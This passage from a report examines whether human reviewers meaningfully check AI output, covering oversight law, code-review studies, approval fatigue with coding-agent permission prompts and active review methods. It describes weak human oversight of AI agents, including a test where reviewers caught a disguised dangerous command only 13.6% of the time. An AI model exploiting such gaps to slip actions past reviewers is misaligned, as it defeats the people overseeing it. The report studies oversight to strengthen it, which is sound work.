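Under section 493.1274 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours. At that maximum, the average is 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who examines slides for only four hours may examine at most 50. Under the regulation, laboratories should not treat the maximum as a target.

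Besides applying the general limit, a supervisor must set a limit for each person based on how well they perform, and reconsider it at least every six months. The supervisor judges performance partly from a second look at 10% of the cases that the person called negative. The laboratory must also record how many slides each person examined and how many hours they spent, so an inspector can calculate their review rate. GitHub's sample approval record contains no equivalent information.

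The regulation allows certain slides of samples from parts of the body other than the cervix to count as half a slide when the cells cover no more than half of the available area. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration extends this rule to cervical slides that a machine has scanned first. The machine selects the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells for a person to examine. If anything there seems abnormal, the person examines the whole slide.

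The example below shows how someone could examine 155 slides in a day and still be within the limit of 100:

| What the person examines | Each slide counts as | Slides in the example | Total towards the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-selected areas only | 0.5 | 120 | 60 |
| Whole slide, without machine selection | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Machine-selected areas, then the whole slide | 1.5 | 10 | 15 |
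| All slides | – | 155 | 100 |

A plain count would treat all 155 slides the same, but the weighted count shows that a person examined most of them only partially. A software team could similarly count a change as half a review when someone reads only the lines that an automated checker has flagged.

These weights measure work, though, not the chance of catching a cancer. Someone who examines only the areas the machine selects could catch far more than half of the abnormalities if it selects well, but will probably miss any abnormal cells it misses. Effective coverage would need weights based on tests of how many abnormalities each type of examination catches. None of those weights could be 1.5, because a detection probability can't exceed 1.

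### Meaningful review in European and UK law

The cytology rule limits how fast people work, but laws on automated decisions usually focus on whether a person had a real influence on the result. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. An example is a bank's refusal of a loan purely because of a computer's score.

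According to the EU data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as fully automated. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

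Under the guidelines, organisations should record how much humans are involved and at what stage. The guidelines set no minimum review time. A description of the process would help an organisation show that its reviewers are allowed to disagree, but evidence from individual cases would be more convincing. For example, the bank could show that the employee had looked at the applicant's income records and had explained why the score was or wasn't reliable.

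UK legislation now includes a similar test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

AI guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, predates the Act but is more specific about evidence. The regulator expects reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation alongside other factors, and recommends monitoring how often they accept or reject the system's output. If reviewers routinely agree with the system, their decisions may count as solely automated unless they can show that they genuinely assessed the cases, so an approval log would not be enough.

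Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and override them. Overseers should also be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Naito points out that such provisions assume reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve.

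The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The system's log must record who they were and when each use started and ended. These records could show that two people had only seconds to check a match, but not what either of them looked at.

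Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The California and Colorado tests

Two American states have written more detailed tests, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules apply when a business uses technology to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee like Daniel could have the knowledge and authority but still fail the test because he didn't analyse anything.

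Colorado's law covers more systems. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" an important decision, such as whether to hire someone, even if a person makes the final choice. The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules in November 2026. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters. The rules presume that a system influenced the decision if it ranks or scores a candidate and the employer sees the result before deciding.

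The employer can challenge that presumption by showing that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output, had the authority and expertise to do so, and "had the time reasonably necessary". In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples and interviews each candidate but also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably overcome it with evidence of that work. The employer can't overcome it if the manager simply hires the top person on the list.

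This makes review time legally relevant, but an employer could truthfully show that a manager's schedule allowed an hour per candidate even if the manager spent only seconds on each. The requirement for an independent review is therefore at least as important as the requirement for enough time, and interview notes would be better evidence of an independent review than a calendar.

The employer can also point to occasions when the person made a decision that was "not consistent" with the AI output. Disagreement is good evidence that someone isn't approving everything, but a short period without any proves little. If an AI system is right 98% of the time, a careful manager who corrects every mistake still has about a two-in-three chance of agreeing with all of its next 20 recommendations. A careless manager could also reject an occasional recommendation at random to look independent.

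Colorado has separate requirements for human reviews that people request after a decision goes against them. According to Staney, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. A person must therefore do the work, but a reviewer who can't use AI to find relevant records may take longer or miss something.

Business groups objected to earlier drafts. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption should be narrower, to match the law's wording. He also criticised the state for not estimating what the rules would cost businesses. If employers have to prove every review, their managers may spend time on paperwork that they could have spent on candidates.

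Nobody yet knows how much time the state will consider "reasonably necessary". Staney reported in early December 2026 that the rules were not yet final and that a court order had paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and employers have 60 days to correct a violation.

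## Logs and surveys of people reviewing AI-written code

Software development is a good place to test whether people have the reviewing capacity that oversight laws assume, because AI agents already write much of the code. Review logs show that people still approve many AI-written changes, but often leave no sign of having examined them. Estimates of how many changes get no review vary, largely because studies count reviews differently.

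### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year. The company put no limit on their use of AI coding tools. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

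The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. Total volume grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Type of review | Earlier share of pull requests | Later share |
|---|---|---|
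| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives rough counts. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, people commented on 39, silently approved 50 and did not review 11. A year later, the company had 310 pull requests for every 100 before. People commented on about 65 of those, silently approved about 150 and did not review about 100. Commented reviews therefore rose by two-thirds, while changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

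The number of commented reviews per person stayed flat, which suggests that reviewers were already examining as much as they could closely. But an AI reviewer may also have pointed out the obvious problems before a person opened the change, leaving the person with less to say, or the code may have needed fewer comments.

A study by He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. The extra time could have been spent waiting rather than reading. Still, the results suggest that human review declined because there was too much to review, rather than because reviewers trusted AI-written code more than other code.

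The company's nominal coverage depends on whether AI reviews count. Human coverage fell by 21 percentage points, but if the company counted AI reviews too, it could report coverage of at least 84%. AI review replaced some human review, and towards the end of the study the company began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval. Effective coverage could have gone up or down, depending on how many defects the AI reviewers caught, which the study did not measure.

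### Whether stable reverts mean that fast approval was harmless

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly across the company and did not rise when developers adopted AI. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because if silent approvals had let through many changes that immediately broke the product, engineers would have had to revert more of them.

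Reverts are much weaker evidence about less obvious harm. Suppose the online shop finds that its refund page sometimes pays customers twice. A developer would probably correct the order of the steps rather than remove the page, so the defect would never appear as a revert. Bug fixes at the company did grow faster than other work. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers had no access to the company's list of known faults, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

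They did check whether authors had to repair their AI-labelled changes soon after merging them. Within seven days of merging one, authors opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so the increase in bug fixes seems mostly to reflect that these authors were busier. The test would miss a fix by a colleague, or one that came a month later.

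Rapid growth in pull requests can also hide a rise in the revert rate. Pull request volume at the company grew by roughly 9% a month, so if engineers revert 3% of changes two months after merging them, those reverts will equal only about 2.5% of the current month's total. A rise in the true rate from 2.5% to 3% could therefore look like no change. He et al. warn about this dilution, and about defects and maintenance problems that reverts never capture. Their measure also counts reverts without identifying the changes that were reverted, so it can't show whether engineers reverted AI-written code more often than other code.

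Even a complete count of escaped defects would not isolate the effect of review. The AI tools improved during the study, so better code could have made up for weaker review. Silent approvals may also never have caught much, in which case relying on them more would do little extra damage. The revert rate could have stayed stable because the added speed did no harm, or because review had been missing defects all along.

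### Unreviewed pull requests on GitHub

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in open-source GitHub projects that at least 100 users had starred, which is similar to bookmarking. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review. Among the rest, AI agents alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed 31%. People visibly took part in reviewing 16% of all the AI-written pull requests.

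Those figures include no human-written pull requests for comparison, so they don't show whether AI-written code gets less oversight. When Duma and colleagues restricted the analysis to projects with both kinds in their data, 71% of the 9,616 AI-written pull requests had a review, compared with 65% of the 5,574 human-written ones. People had taken part in 30% and 31% respectively.

The higher review rate for AI-written changes in these projects came entirely from AI reviewers. AI agents were the only reviewers of 41% of AI-written pull requests, compared with 35% of human-written ones.

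The low overall figure comes mainly from the other projects, which have no human-written pull requests for comparison. Subtracting one set of counts from the other leaves 23,980 AI-written pull requests in these projects, only 26% of which were reviewed. These may be projects where one person directs an agent and nobody else is available to review the work. Human-written changes there might have gone unreviewed too, so the 61% can't be attributed to AI authorship.

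### Why "lgtm" counts as human review

Programmers often approve a change with "lgtm", short for "looks good to me". Duma and colleagues count that comment as human review. Their software sorted people's comments by matching patterns in the text, with one category for instructions to AI agents, another for commands to automated testing systems, and everything else counted as human review. The researchers had planned to separate short workflow remarks such as "lgtm" from technical feedback, but gave up because the two kinds of comment overlapped and the people labelling them often disagreed.

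The software's categories matched the researchers' labels for 96.5% of 800 comments, but that accuracy applies only to the three broad categories. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, 66% of people's comments on the AI-written ones counted as human review, compared with 94% on the human-written ones. The share with technical feedback must be lower, by an unknown amount.

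Another 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Some of these instructions may reflect careful reading. If Ruth noticed that the refund page was paying twice and told an agent to fix it, the software would class her comment as steering the agent, but it would count Daniel's "lgtm" after ten seconds as human review.

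Silent approvals cause a bigger problem for comparisons. Duma and colleagues classify a pull request with no comments as unreviewed, because they couldn't distinguish silent approvals from missing reviews in their data. The study by He and colleagues counts a silent approval as a human review. Under Duma and colleagues' rule, human coverage at the company that doubled its output would have fallen from about 39% to 21%, rather than from 89% to 68%. Both rules are defensible, but a coverage figure means little unless the organisation says which one it used.

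### Comments per thousand lines

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) looked for signs that reviewers were paying less attention. It covered 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, and compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. It counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than the author submitted a formal review within eight weeks, with or without comments.

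| Type of pull request | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| From high-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

The 42 high-volume accounts each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues selected them by volume alone, so the accounts don't necessarily use AI. Their review rate fell partly because the set of active repositories changed. In repositories active throughout, the median quarterly review rate for these accounts was 40%.

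The gap between changes with and without detected AI use also depends on how repositories are weighted. The table gives every pull request equal weight, so repositories that merge many of them dominate the result. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted each repository by its number of regular contributors, the rates for June 2026 were 78.1% with AI and 78.2% without. In a typical contributor's project, people seem to have reviewed AI-written changes about as often as other changes, while people in a few busy repositories merged more of them without review.

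Comments per line fell by more than half, which, according to Bodkin and colleagues, suggests reduced attention. But about two-thirds of that decline came from pull requests getting longer. Their published totals imply that reviewed changes with no detected AI use grew from an average of 366 lines to 603, while comments per change fell from about 1.45 to 1.10. Changes with detected AI use averaged 772 lines and also received about 1.1 comments each.

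This measure has the same weakness as defects per line in the Cisco study. The line counts include tool-generated files, and reviewers may reasonably have little to say about those. But if reviewers leave roughly one comment per change regardless of its length, they may be reading a smaller part of longer changes. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The comparison between AI-written and other code is also imprecise. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in about 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period, but some coding tools leave no trace. Many of the changes in the "no AI use detected" group were probably AI-written, which would help explain why the two groups look similar.

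### Whether the person who prompted the agent is a reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues found a more encouraging trend in public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of merged AI-written pull requests had no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests.

In 40% of AI-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent to make it. The corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. AI-written changes get independent review more often than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author.

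*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people had opened with AI help had no review or comment from another person, compared with 20% of those written without AI. But among merged pull requests opened by AI agents' own accounts, fewer than 2% lacked human feedback.

Some agents open pull requests from their own accounts and others use the developer's account, which explains some of the apparent contradiction between these results. Suppose Ruth asks an agent to change the refund code, reads the result and comments on it. If the agent opened the pull request from its own account, her comment counts as feedback from someone other than the author. If it used her account, she is listed as the author and the change appears to have had no outside review, even if she read the code just as carefully.

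| Study | What counts as a review | AI-written changes reviewed | Human-written changes reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, same projects | A comment from a person or an AI agent | 71% | 65% |
| Duma and colleagues, same projects | A comment from a person | 30% | 31% |
| Bodkin and colleagues, June 2026 | A formal review by someone other than the author | 71% | 79% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, early 2026 | Any human review | About 86% | About 86% |
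| Gao and colleagues, opened by a person using AI | A review or comment from another person | 21% | 80% |
| Gao and colleagues, opened by an agent's account | A review or comment from a person | 98% | 80% |

Only Duma and colleagues' figures include changes that were not merged. The dates of the data also differ. Duma and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both used a collection of pull requests that other researchers first described in 2025, so their data may cover the early period when developers merged agents' work without checking it.

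Timing doesn't explain every disagreement between the studies, since human coverage rose on GitHub while it fell at He and colleagues' company. Agarwal and colleagues also contrast their result with a study of individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less as they reviewed more work by AI agents. That finding and the rise in coverage could both be true, because coverage doesn't measure how closely people review.

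### How quickly people merge AI-written changes

Agarwal and colleagues also found that people merged AI-written pull requests several times faster than human-written ones. In Gao and colleagues' data, the difference was largest for people with no existing code in the project. Their merged changes took an average of 0.18 days (a little over four hours) with AI, compared with 3.7 days without it.

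Newcomers' changes went through surprisingly quickly, and in 87% of cases nobody else left any feedback, compared with 61% for the established contributors who owned the most code. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may be using AI for easy tasks. Some of these "newcomers" may also have been established members, because the researchers identified existing contributors from the names attached to lines of code and did not link different usernames belonging to the same person. A project's owner who used one name for old code and another for pull requests would have been counted as a newcomer, and could have merged the changes without waiting for anybody.

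A fast merge does not show that nobody read the code, because a developer who works with an AI tool may spend an hour checking its output before opening the pull request and then merge it within a minute. Comparing merge times with the limit of 200 lines an hour would wrongly make this developer's review look too fast. When an agent opens the pull request itself, the checking has to happen afterwards, which may be why merged changes from agents' own accounts took 2.4 days on average, close to the times for human-written ones.

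### What reviewers say they do

In surveys, developers describe themselves as more careful with AI-written code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of these, 65% initially trusted AI-written changes less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them.

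The researchers also asked what people usually do when part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in the time available. For human-written changes, 19% said they would block approval until they resolved the doubt, and 20% would approve the change and record the doubt. For AI-written changes, 44% would block approval and 5.5% would approve.

The respondents also reported relying on different evidence for AI-written and human-written code. For AI-written code, 55% said they were most often satisfied by working through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. Fewer relied mainly on tests, and some complained that AI-generated tests were so superficial that passing them was not reassuring. Respondents selected a similar number of checking methods for both, averaging 2.9 for AI-written code and 3.0 for human-written code.

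People's observed behaviour only partly matches these answers. At He and colleagues' company, people commented slightly more on AI-labelled changes but merged them as often as other changes, and they approved about half of all pull requests without comment. In Gao and colleagues' data, people merged 83% of changes written without AI and 81% of those that people had opened with AI help, but only 55% of those from agents' own accounts. Reviewers may become more demanding when the author is visibly an AI agent.

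Studies also disagree about whether AI-written code goes through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference.

The gap between what people say and what they do may come partly from who answered the survey. The survey team emailed 516 developers from projects with AI-written pull requests, all of whom had posted at least one review comment. They also emailed 3,357 developers from other active projects and advertised on LinkedIn. The survey received 261 initial responses, so even if all of them came from the emails, the response rate was below 7%. People who approve everything without commenting were probably less likely to be invited or to answer.

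The question about blocking approval also applies only when a reviewer already has a doubt, and a strict rule for handling doubts catches few defects if reviewers rarely have doubts. Daniel could truthfully say that he blocks any AI-written change he is unsure about and still approve the refund change after ten seconds, because he never read far enough to become unsure.

Experiments are another reason to be cautious about self-reports. In the eye-tracking study described earlier, many reviewers seemed unaware that an AI label had affected them. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

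### Approval fatigue

People who work with AI agents also make many small approval decisions before there is a pull request to review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by default required approval at the time for every file it wrote and every terminal command it ran. A long task could therefore produce many requests.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term *approval fatigue* for users' loss of close attention as they keep approving an agent's requests. They argue that users have to do their own work while also judging whether each action is safe, which requires keeping track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and what could go wrong. Doing this continuously is tiring, and users are usually rewarded for approving because the work continues.

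Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it over time, because they get less practice doing the work themselves. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their position paper draws on other people's evidence, much of it from other kinds of automation, so it plausibly explains careless approval but does not measure how common it is.

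Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. The company suggests that manual review can become habitual, but also says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

A high approval rate alone does not prove rubber-stamping. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which would do damage. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but has only a 3% chance of catching each harmful request, and so catches about one of the 30 on average.

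If harmful requests are rare, a user's refusals may have little to do with safety. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who approves 97% refuses at least 29 harmless requests of every 1,000, perhaps because they want the agent to try a different approach. That user may be paying close attention to the work and still miss the one dangerous command.

Approval fatigue also implies a change over time, which a single average can't show. Better evidence would be the same person approving similar requests faster after several hours, or becoming as willing to approve deleting a folder as reading a file. Even a rising approval rate might not be due to fatigue, since users may learn which tasks an agent does well and give it more of those.

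Giving people requests they ought to refuse tests more directly how closely they review. In the company's tests, people caught a disguised dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. This is much stronger evidence of weak review than the 97% approval rate, although a disguised command may fool even a careful reader.

Anthropic has since made "auto mode", in which software decides most permission requests, the default for many users. Anthropic reports that the mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. The company sells the product, so it has an interest in that result.

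Filtering out routine requests would change the approval rate even if people were exactly as careful as before. Suppose a user refuses three requests in 100, and software then starts handling 90 of the harmless ones. The user now sees ten requests and refuses the same three, so their approval rate drops from 97% to 70%.

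## Reviews that require proof of what was examined

Approving a change usually takes one click, however closely the reviewer read it. An *active review* requires the reviewer to produce something that shows what they examined, such as a written answer, a test or a spoken explanation. Experiments give this approach moderate support, but most took place long before AI tools could write the answers.

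### Questions that only the document can answer

In *Active Design Reviews* (1985), Parnas and Weiss described a method they had used at the US Naval Research Laboratory while redeveloping the flight software for the Navy's A-7E aircraft. In a conventional design review, reviewers received a mass of documents weeks ahead, read what they could, and then discussed the design in a large meeting. Often nobody was responsible for any particular part, and a reviewer who hadn't understood the design could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

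Parnas and Weiss had the designers question the reviewers. Reviewers completed questionnaires that they could answer only by studying the document, and some questions required them to write short programs that used the design. Each reviewer checked assigned sections for one kind of problem. For software that controlled the devices on a Navy aircraft, an expert on a device checked whether the design's assumptions would still hold if the Navy replaced that device. A programmer checked whether the same assumptions were consistent with what the software was supposed to do. Together, the reviewers checked every section for every kind of problem. The designers then read the answers and met the reviewers in small groups, where the designers could ask them to defend their answers. A few people also reviewed the design as a whole, in case the questionnaires had missed something.

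One of the questions was "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" If the designers had asked only whether such an assumption existed, a reviewer could have answered "yes" without opening the document. Reviewers also had to justify accepting a design decision as well as rejecting one.

A passive question about the refund change would be "Does the code prevent duplicate refunds?" Daniel could tick "yes" after ten seconds. An active version would be "List each condition the code checks before it pays, and identify what keeps that condition true until the payment is complete." The reviewer would write that the code checks whether the order has already been refunded, then find nothing that stops a second request from passing the same check. Ruth read those lines without noticing that they were in the wrong order, but she would probably notice if she had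 to answer the active question. It doesn't reveal the fault, because it doesn't mention double clicks, and the shop could use it for other changes that move money. It would not help her find an unrelated fault, such as a refund that goes to the wrong account.

Clements (2000), in *Active Reviews for Intermediate Designs*, estimates that an active design review takes one to two days of reviewer work plus a full day of discussion. That much time may be reasonable for the design of an aircraft's software, but a 120-line change would justify only a question or two.

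Parnas and Weiss report finding "many more errors" than a conventional review would have, but give no counts. They also invented the method, so their judgement is weak evidence that it works.

### Checklists and reading from a perspective

Later researchers measured whether structured reading helps. The simplest structure is a checklist of things to look for, usually written as yes-or-no questions. In *perspective-based reading*, each reviewer reads the document as someone who will use it and produces something that person would need. A reviewer reading as a tester writes tests, one reading as a designer sketches a design, and one reading as a user drafts a manual. The reviewers also answer questions about the document as they work.

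In *The empirical investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues (1996) tested the method on professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 12 in a pilot and 14 in a second run. The developers looked for planted defects in software requirements, first with their usual method and then, after training, from one of the three perspectives. The researchers combined individual readers' results into imaginary teams of three and counted the defects that at least one member had found.

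| Run and documents | Defects found, usual method | Defects found, perspective-based reading | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 pilot, general | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.07 |
| 1994 pilot, NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.43 |
| 1995, general | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.04 |

The gains may partly reflect practice, because everyone used the usual method first. Basili and colleagues chose that order because people who had learned the new method might have kept using it when asked to go back to the usual one.

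Under the usual method, detection on the NASA documents also rose from 30% in the first run to 79% in the second, a much larger change than any due to the reading technique. After the pilot, the researchers had decided to shorten those documents, correct the background description, add a practice session, and move people from their own desks to a classroom. The second run also had different participants, so the cause is uncertain. But a team might gain more by giving reviewers shorter, clearer material and an uninterrupted hour than by teaching them a new reading technique.

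*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) is more relevant to code review. The researchers trained 60 developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany, in three runs of 20 people each, and had them inspect C programs of 375 to 915 lines. Everyone used a 27-question checklist on one program and perspective-based reading on another, and the order varied. For perspective-based reading, one person in each team of two wrote a description of what each function did and compared it with the specification. The other wrote test cases and worked through the code by hand.

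| Run | Minutes per reader, checklist | Minutes per reader, perspective | Extra defects found by perspective teams (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 115 | 146 | 13 | 0.007 |
| Second | 119 | 133 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Third | 168 | 151 | 15 | 0.02 |

The gains in the table are approximate because they come from multiplying the published effect sizes by their standard deviations. In the first two runs, the perspective readers may have found more only because they spent longer. Extra time can't explain the third run, where they found more despite taking less time on average.

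Laitenberger and colleagues also used the descriptions and test cases to check whether people had followed the method, and found that they had. A ticked checklist provides no comparable evidence. The developers still preferred the checklist, which 57% chose as the easiest method, compared with 18% for perspective-based reading.

Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) found less favourable results in *Are the perspectives really different?*. They divided 30 graduate students equally among the user, tester and designer perspectives. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, how quickly they found them, or which defects they covered. This is evidence against the idea that readers with different perspectives catch different defects. The benefit in the earlier experiments may instead have come from making each reader build something, but Regnell and colleagues can't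 confirm that because all their students built something.

Similar methods have a mixed record. According to Basili and colleagues, a 1995 experiment by Porter found that readers assigned to look for particular types of defect did about 35% better than those using a checklist or no method, and that readers with a checklist did no better than those with no method. Laitenberger and colleagues note that two later experiments with students failed to confirm this benefit. In another student experiment, people with no method found more defects than those who followed questions based on the software's inputs and outputs, although differences in experience may have affected the result.

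### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers who work with AI often see its answer before forming their own view. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that their errors are then no longer independent of the AI's. In the earlier example, two reviewers who each missed 30% of defects independently would together miss 9%. But if the first is an AI, and the person misses 60% of the defects the AI missed after reading that it found no problems, the pair will miss 18%.

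A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them. They recruited people online to look at photographs of meals and choose an ingredient to replace with one lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an answer but misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of cases. In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people:

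| Design | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Chose the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 57% |
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |

With the forcing designs, people accepted wrong AI suggestions a quarter less often. But people without AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong, so the designs removed only part of the harm.

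Overall accuracy barely changed, so the forcing designs probably led people to give fewer correct answers when the AI was right. Judging from the figures, people in those cases chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the forcing designs, compared with 72% with the ordinary designs. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, but it probably is for a fault that pays customers twice.

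The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. The wait also added 30 seconds to each question, in a session where 26 questions and the accompanying surveys took 15 minutes on average.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but not as significantly less trustworthy or appealing. Those who trusted the AI or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose a review tool by staff preference could therefore pick the one that let the most errors through. The benefit of the forcing designs was clear only among people who enjoy demanding thought, and a tired reviewer may not want to think that hard.

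A code review tool could apply this by hiding an AI reviewer's comments until the person had submitted their own. When AI also wrote the code, the change itself is a suggested answer. Before opening it, Ruth could list what a refund page must never do, such as refund the same order twice, and then check the code against her list. The experiment with meals gives some reason to try this, but choosing an ingredient is much simpler than tracing how two requests interact.

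### The comprehension audit

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed the *comprehension audit*, in which an AI company questions staff in person about work they have approved. Each audit would cover a whole piece of research or development, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, which may consist of hundreds of commits spread over many pull requests. The company would question the people who directed the work and accepted its results, even if AI did nearly all of it.

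Auditors with relevant expertise choose a piece of work and study its code, records and results without telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. The company proposes who attends, but the auditors can add anyone who had a material role. Staff may use AI tools to find and display material during the meeting, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must also disclose anything they learned after the work was finished.

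Bodkin and colleagues set different standards for different topics. Staff need a thorough understanding of the design, how the software behaves, and why they made their decisions. They need good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis behind them. They don't have to explain an AI model's behavior beyond what the field understands. No one person needs to know everything, but somebody present must be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

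The auditors grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure:

- **Pass:** someone could adequately explain every important aspect the auditors examined.
- **Conditional pass:** there were gaps in a less critical part, or an expert had left and a colleague still had to learn the work. The company has a deadline to fix this.
- **Failure:** there was a significant gap in an important part, or a general pattern of poor understanding. The company must pause any release that depends on the work until its staff can show they understand it.

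Staff can appeal, and a poor grade should not affect their performance reviews. This is meant to make people more willing to admit what they don't know.

A pass shows that people understand the work, but the work may still have defects. In one of the two fictional cases that accompany the proposal, a team takes a shortcut under deadline pressure and still passes because it can explain what it put off. Ines could pass for the same reason, since she knew about the double payment when she approved the change. Daniel would be more likely to fail the audit, because he couldn't explain how the code pays a customer.

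Bodkin and colleagues have no pilot results. They propose a trial of at least 22 audits over about three months, which they estimate would take 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 52 hours per audit. Two auditors would grade each case separately, with a target of at least 90% agreement. A trial that found no gaps would be hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, the staff might understand their work well or the questions might be too easy.

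### Answers written by AI

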